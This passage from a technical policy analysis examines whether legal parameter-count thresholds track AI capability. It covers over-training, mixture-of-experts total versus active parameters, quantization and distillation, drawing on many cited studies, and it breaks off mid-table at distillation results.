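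In a newer and more direct comparison of small and large models, Huang and colleagues measured how well ordinary models of four sizes predicted the correct answers in 37 groups of tasks, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Their tokens-per-parameter ratios exclude the embedding table's parameters. A model with 271 million parameters and 350 tokens per parameter scored 0.765, practically the same as a model with 778 million parameters and 12.5 tokens per parameter (0.767). With 50 tokens per parameter, the larger model reached 0.696, while the smaller one reached only 0.738 even after four passes through its training text. So a small model can overtake an undertrained one almost three times its size, but a moderate amount of additional text puts the larger model well ahead again.

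Small models gain a further advantage if users let them try a problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares models given the same training compute and the same inference compute per problem. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it gets more attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best over-trained model had 37 million parameters and succeeded on 49.9% of the problems, with about 27 attempts at each. The best compute-optimal model had 455 million parameters and succeeded on 27.3%, with about two attempts at each.

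The over-trained models won on all eight tasks in the study, though every model did badly on some of them. On one set of easy science questions, the over-trained models won by 0.14% to 0.07%. The scores are pass@k rates, which count a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. In practice, someone has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy when the answer is a program that can be run and much harder when the question is open-ended.

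The optimizer also affects how much a small model gains from training on more text. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) compared four optimizers on models with 51 to 253 million parameters, in runs of up to 256 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. One optimizer, ADANA, started behind two of the others but gained on both as training went on, and it passed one of them in the longest runs. Anyone who sets a parameter threshold based on today's small models is therefore also assuming today's optimizers. All of these 2026 experiments used models with under a billion parameters, so they are much better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect would be in a frontier model.

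### What limits over-training

Training a smaller model for longer takes more text, and the supply of text is finite. The 20-billion-parameter model in the example needs 16.2 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3, so a large company could find enough text in English, but a developer working in Kazakh could not find that much in Kazakh.

A developer who runs out of fresh text can repeat the text it has, with diminishing returns. In the formulas that Huang and colleagues fitted, four passes over the same text were worth as much as one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh text, for a model with 134 million parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) shows that after many repetitions the loss starts to rise, because the model fits the repeated text too closely. Larger models reach this point sooner. Scarce text is thus an obstacle to over-training,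 but it is also a reason not to build a very large model.

Over-training can also cause damage that appears only after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more text always made the model better. Afterwards, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on standard benchmarks.

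The researchers' explanation is that a given change to a model's parameters harms its performance more the longer the model has trained. They confirmed the pattern in smaller models they trained themselves. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

This limit sets in too late to help a parameter threshold much, because the better version of OLMo-1B had already trained on 2,300 tokens per parameter, more than 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three of their tasks, the best ratio fell somewhat, but the over-trained models still beat the compute-optimal ones.

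Two models with the same loss can also differ in their skills. Gadre and colleagues could predict their largest model's average error over 17 tasks to within 0.05% on one of the three text collections. Their predictions for single tasks on that collection were off by 5% to 26%, and one on another collection was off by 80%. Loss is a much better guide to general ability than to any particular skill. A regulator worried about help with biological weapons couldn't tell from the formula or the parameter count whether the 20-billion-parameter model in the example would be better or worse at it than the 70-billion-parameter one.

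## Experiments on sparse models: which parameters to count

A dense model has one parameter count, but a sparse model has both a total and an active count. In the largest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, the total is roughly 15 to 30 times the active count. A law that uses only the word "parameters" does not specify which count applies.

### How a sparse model routes a token

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part lets the model draw on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward part with many alternatives, called experts, and adds a router, a small grid of weights that selects among them. A token passes through the layer in four steps:

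1. The attention part processes the token with all its parameters.
2. The router multiplies the token's row of numbers by its own weights, which gives one score per expert.
3. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into shares that add up to one.
4. Only these experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the shares.

Suppose a layer has four experts, the router scores them 2, 0.5, 1 and −1 for a token, and the layer keeps the top two. The first and third experts process the token, with shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing. The next token may go to different experts, and the next layer has its own router and experts. The model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, though it normally uses nearly all of them over a long text.

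DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores 671 billion parameters across all its layers and embedding tables but uses about 37 billion per token. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts the parameters layer by layer. A typical layer has 187 million in its attention part, 1.8 million in its router and 44 million in each of 257 experts, or 11.5 billion altogether. One expert processes every token, and the router picks eight of the other 256. Each token therefore uses about 585 million of the layer's parameters, including 396 million in the nine experts.

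Experts are less specialized than their name suggests. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that their routing patterns can overlap, and there may be no clean "math expert" among them. Some experts may process very few tokens. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) first trained a small sparse model without any mechanism to spread tokens across its experts. Within 100 training steps, most layers were sending nearly every token to the same expert, but the parameters of the other experts still counted towards the total.

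### One word, two counts

None of the six legal texts that count parameters distinguishes total from active parameters. In most of them a model "has" or "contains" parameters, which favours counting the total, since a model contains its idle experts too. But developers often publish both figures in the model's name. Sebastian Raschka explains that "235B-A22B" means 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. A developer whose model exceeds a legal threshold in total parameters but not in active ones has a reason to argue that only active parameters count.

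Whether a threshold counts total or active parameters, it can treat equally good models differently. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. The sparse model finished with slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark results, using less than a seventh of the compute. A threshold of one billion active parameters would cover only the dense model, while a threshold of ten billion total parameters would cover only the sparse one.

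Counting active parameters also gives developers an easy way around the rule. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues increased the total number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the compute per token constant. The loss kept falling as experts were added, at every training budget they tried, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer could therefore stay just below an active-parameter threshold and keep improving the model by adding experts, which mainly requires more memory.

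A rule based on total parameters closes this loophole, but it puts a model with idle or rarely used experts in the same class as a dense model that uses all its parameters.

### Experiments at equal compute

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested which total and active parameter counts work best for a fixed amount of training compute. They trained models with between 0% and 98% of their experts inactive, on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, and looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each budget and level of sparsity. As sparsity rose, the best total count went up, the best active count went down, and the loss fell. Among compute-optimal models trained on the same budget, a threshold on active parameters would therefore catch those with the highest loss first.

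*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reproduces the pattern in new runs at five compute budgets. Both studies let the total parameter count grow without limit, although real hardware limits it. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both the total and the compute, loss was lowest at an intermediate level of sparsity, and a dense design was usually best for models below about 500 million parameters.

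Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, made the comparison that matters most for a legal threshold. They trained three models with the same total of 1.1 billion parameters and the same compute, about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One was dense, and the other two had two or four experts per layer and used one of them per token. A model with fewer active parameters needs less compute per token, so it could train on more text. The losses below come from the formula that the researchers fitted to more than 280 runs:

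| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 12 billion | 2.62 |
| 2 | 1.1 billion | 0.71 billion | 18.7 billion | 2.61 |
| 4 | 1.1 billion | 0.43 billion | 31 billion | 2.60 |

The gaps are small, but the sparse models also reached lower losses in the actual runs. A one-billion-parameter threshold would cover all three models if it counted total parameters, but only the dense model, the weakest of the three, if it counted active parameters.

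A sparse model doesn't always beat a dense one of equal total size and compute. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. The 2-billion sparse models beat the dense one only if they used between about 15% and 48% of their parameters per token. The best share was about 20% at both sizes. A sparse model at that share trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model, but it stayed ahead on validation text (text held back from training) even when both trained on the same text, with the sparse model repeating it.

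How sparse models compare with dense ones also depends on training length. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens and better after 4 billion.

Li and colleagues dispute the finding by Abnar and colleagues at Apple that the best level of sparsity rises with model size. They found no such change and suspect that the Apple models had too little training. Both studies tested models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which uses 5.5% of its parameters per token. If the 15% to 48% range holds at that size, a dense model with 671 billion parameters and the same training compute would be stronger than DeepSeek-V3, so the total count would overstate what the sparse model can do.

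### Testing the square-root rule

Since both counts mislead, a legislator might look for a number in between. A common rule of thumb treats a sparse model as equivalent to a dense one of this size:

equivalent size = √(total parameters × active parameters)

For DeepSeek-V3, this rule gives √(671 × 37) ≈ 158 billion. The rule is convenient but has little support. For instance, *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies a variant of it to the experts' parameters, and the only justification it gives is that the variant is consistent with intuition.

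Several of the experiments compare sparse and dense models trained on the same number of tokens, which allows a direct test of which parameters to count. Wael trained a sparse model and two dense ones on 426 million tokens of simple stories. The dense model that matched the sparse model's active parameter count reached a loss of 1.655, and the one that matched its total count reached 1.561. The sparse model's loss was between these, at 1.579, which by interpolation corresponds to a dense model with about 19.7 million parameters.

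The formula from Ludziejewski and colleagues allows the same calculation for two of their larger configurations, at 16 billion tokens each. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek model, performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter dense model trained on the same amount of text.

| Sparse model | Total | Active | Square-root estimate | Dense model with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wael's model | 21.1 million | 14.8 million | 17.6 million | 19.7 million |
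| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 4 experts | 3.0 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | 5.0 billion | 0.32 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.9 billion |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | 7 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 3.9 billion | 6.1 billion |

The estimate is nearly right for DeepSeekMoE, more than a third too low for Ling-mini-beta and more than a third too high for the model with 32 experts. That is better than either count alone, which can be off by a factor of five or more. But the errors go in both directions, so no constant correction would fix them.

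These differences probably reflect how the models are designed. Ling-mini-beta has many small experts and uses several at a time, while the Ludziejewski models have a few large experts and use one at a time. Tian and colleagues found that expert size and training budget both affect how much a model gains from sparsity, but the square-root formula includes neither.

The square-root rule does worst on extreme designs. *The qs Inequality* (2026) rates Switch-C, an older model that has 2,048 experts in a layer and uses one, as equal in quality to a dense model only about three times the size of its base. The rule would give a far larger multiple.

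The equivalent size also changes with the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests how many facts a model can recall. Among 41 sparse models, the total count explained 67% of the variation in recall, and the active count explained 41%. A sparse model recalled slightly more than a dense one of the same total size. But in the Apple study, denser models did better on reading comprehension than sparse ones with the same loss.

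The sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B has more than seven times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-4B, but in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) it solved 240 of 256 school mathematics problems and the dense model solved 237. Both scores are close to the maximum, so this test could hardly have revealed a large difference. Still, a regulator worried about memorized facts has a reason to count total parameters, and that reason may not apply to a regulator worried about reasoning.

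### Four released models in three orders

A law would apply to released models, which differ in many more ways than the models in a controlled experiment. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI; Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta; and A.X K2, a 2026 model from the Korean company SKT. The figures for A.X K2 come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3's training tokens. Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters. Abnar and colleagues checked that this version of the formula stays close to a detailed calculation at every sparsity level they used.

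| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion (1st) | 32 billion (4th) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ (3rd) |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion (2nd) | 33 billion (3rd) | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (3rd) | 37 billion (2nd) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (2nd) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (4th) | 405 billion (1st) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (1st) |

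Ranking the four models by total parameters gives the exact reverse of ranking them by active parameters. A threshold of 500 billion total parameters would cover the three sparse models but not Llama, while a threshold of 100 billion active parameters would cover only Llama. Ranking by training compute gives the same top two as ranking by active parameters, but Kimi K2 and A.X K2 switch places because SKT trained A.X K2 on little more than half as much text as was used for Kimi K2.

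Mistakenly using the total parameter count in the compute formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is about 18 times too high. The error moves the model from well below the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to well above it.

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beats the base version of Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, with the clearest lead in mathematics and programming. Total parameter count also ranks DeepSeek-V3 higher, but active parameter count, training compute and the square-root estimate (158 billion against 405 billion) all rank Llama higher. DeepSeek chose the tests, and its training text and methods differed from Meta's, so this one pair of models is weak evidence about which measure is best in general. It does show that a threshold on active parameters can miss the stronger of two prominent models by a wide margin.

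Total parameter count can also rank models incorrectly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a sparse model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. Its developers compared it with four open-weight models released at about the same time, most of them larger on both counts, and it came first or second on most tests of programming and multi-step tool use. Neither count would have ranked these models correctly, although this comparison too comes from the model's own developers.

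Additional training also leaves both counts unchanged. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which later updates extend to 2026 models, describes Kimi K2.5 as having 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, the same as K2. Moonshot AI built it by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. By the 6ND estimate, this roughly doubled the training compute, to 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

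Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Measured by active parameters, it is about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which was released two years earlier.

### Other ways to get a different number

Specifying "total" or "active" parameters in a statute would remove the largest ambiguity but leave several smaller ones. Sebastian Raschka advises checking whether a published active count includes shared experts, dense layers, embeddings and the output layer, because developers follow no common standard. Researchers also lack a common standard. Tian and colleagues report 2.8 billion active parameters for DeepSeekMoE, while Li and colleagues report 2.5 billion.

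Counting or excluding embeddings can determine which side of a one-billion-parameter threshold a small model falls on. Embeddings make up a larger share of a sparse model's active count than of its total. One model in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has 1.01 billion total parameters and 302 million active parameters, and both counts include 197 million in its embedding and output tables. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves embeddings out of the active count, which would give the same model only 105 million active parameters.

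The choice of which parameters to count affects even Wael's experiment. His sparse model is the same size as the larger dense one if embeddings are counted, and 40% larger if they aren't.

Large models can have the same problem. The online table *MoE Model Sparsity* lists LongCat Flash Lite with 68.5 billion parameters, about 31 billion of which are in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Some of the model's experts do no computation, so the number of active parameters varies by token, and any single active count is an average. Mistral Large 3 has 673 billion parameters in its language model alone and 675 billion with the part that processes images. This difference matters only if a threshold falls between the two counts.

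Google's Gemma 3n models are named for their "effective" parameter counts. E2B and E4B have about 5 and 8 billion parameters but can run in roughly as much memory as models with 2 and 4 billion, because a device can keep some of the parameters outside its fast memory. The effective count describes memory use, which helps someone choosing a model for a phone, but a regulator can't use it to judge what the model can do.

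Reusing layers has the opposite effect to sparsity, because passing a token through the same block of layers many times adds computation without adding parameters. Geiping and colleagues built a model that does this in 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters. With enough repetitions, it used as much computation per token as an ordinary model with about 50 billion, and its results on reasoning tests improved as the repetitions increased. Even the total parameter count understates such a model's computation per token, which the user can change after training.

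Adapters make it unclear which parameters belong to a developer's model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common type of adapter adds two thin grids, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. The developer may publish the adapter alone, as a file with perhaps a few million parameters that works only when loaded into a model with billions. If a law counts only the parameters in the file, the developer is far below any threshold in use. If it counts those in the combined model, someone who trained less than 1% of the parameters may take on the duties for all of them.

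## Experiments on quantization: the same count with fewer bits

Quantization leaves a model's parameter count unchanged, but with fewer bits each parameter can take fewer values.

### Rounding the parameters

A parameter stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, and one stored in 4 bits has 16. A common method, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe, takes a group of parameters, often 128 of them, and spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and the largest. With b bits, the gap between neighbouring values is:

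step = (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Quantization then rounds each parameter to the nearest allowed value, which leaves the parameter count unchanged. The small layer from the start keeps its eight parameters, which include the weights 0.5, −1 and 3. At 4 bits the step is 4/15, or about 0.27, so 0.5 becomes 0.6, while −1 and 3 don't change. With inputs of 1, 2 and 0 and a bias of 0.2, the output changes from −1.3 to −1.2. At 2 bits the only allowed values are −1, 0.33, 1.67 and 3, so 0.5 becomes 0.33 and the output is −1.47.

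Anyone with a copy of a finished model can round its weights this way, which is called post-training quantization. Better methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use a small sample of text to choose a rounding that changes the model's outputs less. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training, so the model adapts to the coarser values. Low-precision training also rounds the data passing through the layers, which makes training cheaper. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter sparse model that reached nearly the same loss in a 4-bit format (3.335) as in 16 bits (3.328).

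### Who can run the model

The memory a model needs is its parameter count times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

70 × 10⁹ × 16 / 8 = 140 GB

70 × 10⁹ × 4 / 8 = 35 GB

A law that counts parameters treats the 16-bit and 4-bit versions as identical, although they need different hardware. The 16-bit version needs at least two data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. The 4-bit version fits on one, and also on a well-equipped desktop computer, though it may run slowly there. In practice the memory figures are slightly higher, because memory must also hold the step for each group of parameters and the text being processed.

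Some developers now release their models at about 4 bits per weight. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the experts' weights, which make up over 90% of the total, are stored at 4.25 bits each. Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives that model's file size.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size as released |
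|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 42 GB | 14 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 234 GB | 65 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | about 2,000 GB | 594 GB |

The smaller OpenAI model runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, and the larger one runs on a single 80 GB processor. At 16 bits, the larger one would need three of these processors. If a developer releases only a 16-bit version, someone else can quantize it. NVIDIA has published a 4-bit version of Kimi K3.

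This matters most for a law like the Massachusetts bill, which placed its duties on whoever operates a model. Quantization would have let more people run a given model at home, so more people would have had to register, even though nothing the bill measured had changed.

### What the model loses

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, quantized Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models after training and tested them on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. The table shows the best score at each precision among the methods that round only the weights:

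| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 43.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 52.2 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.5 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 70.0 | 28.1 |

Quantizing to 8 bits causes no measurable drop in scores, and quantizing to 4 bits lowers the scores of the three largest models by about one point. Below 4 bits the scores fall quickly, and at 2 bits even the largest model is barely better than guessing. Qwen3-32B at 3 bits does worse than Qwen3-14B at 4 bits, so a threshold of 20 billion parameters would cover only the weaker of the two.

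The 3-bit column probably understates how well models can do at 3 bits, since Zheng and colleagues used only AWQ there. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six sets of reasoning and programming problems. The sparse Qwen3-30B averaged 74.8% at 16 bits. At 3 bits it averaged 74.7% with GPTQ but 68.4% with AWQ. The comparison used at most 100 questions per test, so a gap of a point or two means little, but these two methods differ by 6.3 points.

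Quantization reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues tested models trained to reason using the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.5% at 16 bits, 73.7% at 4 bits and 71.3% at 3 bits. On the hardest mathematics problems, its score fell 10 points at 3 bits. The average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 48.7% at 16 bits to 47.4% at 4 bits and 38.1% at 3 bits.

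Larger models generally tolerate rounding better, as *Towards Green AI* (2026) also reports. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a narrow counterexample: when only certain attention components were cut to 4 bits, a greater share of the damage reached the output in larger models. Because that experiment isolates one mechanism, it is weak evidence about a whole model's score.

Some of the damage from quantization appears as extra inference compute instead of wrong answers. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, wrote nearly four times as many reasoning tokens as the original. At 4 bits, every method except plain rounding lengthened the reasoning by 15% or less on average. Liu and colleagues had seen no lengthening at 4 bits, so any effect there is small.

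Long reasoning can also produce wrong answers. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that overthinking, or reasoning on when the model should stop, caused 52% of a 3-bit model's errors and 26% of the 16-bit model's. A benchmark may therefore understate what a heavily quantized model could do if a user found a way to stop it in time.

### An effective parameter count

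If fewer bits make a parameter less useful, a regulator might try to count parameters at a discount. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, worked out such a discount from 465 training runs. For a model trained with its weights at P bits, they replace the parameter count N in the loss formula with an effective count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding, and their fit gives about 2.67 for the weights. If we ignore the small offset in their fit, a model with 70 billion parameters has an effective count of about 66 billion at 8 bits and 54 billion at 4 bits.

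The formula also shows why developers might choose more parameters with fewer bits. A 35-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits both take up 70 GB, but the second has nearly twice the effective parameter count. A threshold of 50 billion parameters would cover only the 8-bit model, which is the right result in this case because the formula predicts that it is the better model if both train on the same text.

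But a legislator couldn't write this discount into a statute, because two models with the same parameter count and the same number of bits could need different discounts, depending on the method. Kumar and colleagues estimated that training at 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of compute. With a different training method, *QuEST* (2025) moved the best precision to about 4 bits and kept training stable even at 1 bit. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective count but fits a new constant. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a simpler kind of model, finds that rounding to evenly spaced values shrinks the effective size, while spacing the values in proportion to their magnitude preserves it.

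### Whether over-trained models suffer more

Kumar and colleagues used a separate formula for models quantized after training. The loss added by quantization grew with the amount of training text and shrank with model size. Doubling the text raised this added loss by about 42%, and doubling the parameters lowered it by about 21%. In their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, additional text eventually made the quantized version worse. They suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its parameters, so rounding them destroys more.

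*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantized versions of the Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Doubling the training text made the increase in loss from quantization about 44% larger. If this held for current models, it would give parameter thresholds some support, because a small over-trained model would be hard to compress further.

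The pattern does not extrapolate well. The Pythia formula predicts that 4-bit rounding with GPTQ raises the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.5 once it has trained on 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B trained on about twice that many, yet Zheng and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ raised the perplexity of its base version only from 10.4 to 10.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.02. The models and test texts differ, but that can hardly explain a prediction more than 20 times too high.

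For *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding stayed about level for trillions of tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower this rate towards the end of training, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of lowering it for an effect of training on more text.

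To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters. With the learning-rate schedule from the 2024 study, the damage grew with the amount of text, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With another schedule, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. Kumar and colleagues had also tried a second schedule on their 30-million-parameter model, and the damage still grew. The amount of text may therefore matter for very small models, but the newer evidence suggests that developers of larger ones can avoid much of the damage.

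Some sign of the older pattern remains at 3 bits. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lost more performance than Llama 3 8B, which had trained on less than half as much text. The two developers also used different methods, so this comparison can't show that the extra text was the cause.

### Models trained for very few bits

Quantization-aware training can recover much of the accuracy a model loses when its weights are rounded to fewer bits. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 4.8% of the problems in a mathematics test after GPTQ rounded it to 2 bits, and 78.3% after quantization-aware training at the same bit width. Neither the parameter count nor the number of bits distinguishes the two versions.

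Moonshot AI used the same approach in the last stage of training Kimi K2 Thinking. In its announcement, the company reports all of the model's benchmark results at 4 bits, including 71.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. It also reports that using 4 bits roughly doubled the model's speed. The results show that a 4-bit model can be very capable, but without 16-bit scores for comparison, we can't tell from the announcement how much rounding reduced the scores.

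BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a Microsoft model with about 2 billion parameters, goes further. The weights in its main layers can only be −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, as *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) explains, hence the "1.58" in the model's name. If packed perfectly, two billion such weights would take up about 0.4 GB, the same as 200 million 16-bit parameters. A one-billion-parameter threshold would cover BitNet but not a 16-bit model with 900 million parameters, which needs more than four times the memory.

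### Whether file size would work better

Quantization leaves a model's parameter count unchanged, so a model above a parameter threshold stays above it. Continuing to regulate the model is reasonable down to about 4 bits, because it keeps nearly all of its ability. But a parameter count doesn't measure how much information each parameter holds or how many people can run the model. The information per parameter matters mainly below 4 bits, where models with the same count can differ enormously in ability. Quantizing to 4 bits already lets more people run a model, which increases the risk from any dangerous ability it has, especially if its weights are open.

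File size depends on both the number of parameters and the bits per parameter, and anyone who has the file can check it, but it is a poor measure of ability. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits and a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits both took up about 14.5 GB, but the first solved 52% of a set of programming tasks and the second 35%. A weaker model can even have a larger file. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 2 bits averaged 44.2% on eight tests, while one with 125 million parameters at 4 bits averaged 47.5%. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter shows that the weaker model's parameters take up six times as much space.

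File size is also much easier to game than a parameter count. Suppose a law covered every model whose file was larger than 100 GB. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could avoid it by releasing only the 35 GB version, which would score perhaps a point lower on a benchmark. The law would then exempt the version that far more people can run. A rule that instead covered files below a certain size would mostly apply to weak models.

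A legislator could close this loophole by calculating every file's size as if the model used 16 bits per parameter. But that size is always two bytes times the parameter count, so the limit would again be a parameter-count threshold. Memory requirements are more useful after other evidence has shown that a model is dangerous, because they help a regulator estimate how many people could run it.

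## Experiments on distillation: capability moved into smaller models

Distillation, unlike quantization, produces a new model, the student, which can have hundreds of times fewer parameters than the teacher it learned from.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A student can copy the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.8, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually came next, Canberra, so the student's loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Distillation compares all the probabilities, q for the teacher and p for the student, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

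KL = sum of q × log(q/p) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.4) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.19

The divergence is zero only if the student agrees with the teacher on every word. Each token therefore carries more information than in ordinary training, for example that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. Developers often mix the two losses, as Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, do:

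loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × KL

Alternatively, the teacher generates text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the student trains on it like any other text. The student then receives only the words the teacher generated.

A teacher model's text is much easier to get than its probabilities. Anyone with a paid account can collect a closed model's answers, but to match its probabilities, a developer normally needs the teacher's weights and a student that splits text into the same tokens. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it token by token, normally has the same requirements. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) notes that this method requires the teacher's weights and that running DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher takes at least one extra server.

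### The DeepSeek-R1 students

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the 671-billion-parameter base version of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then distilled R1 into six open models from the Qwen and Llama families by fine-tuning them on 800,000 text samples generated with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these six models.

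The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
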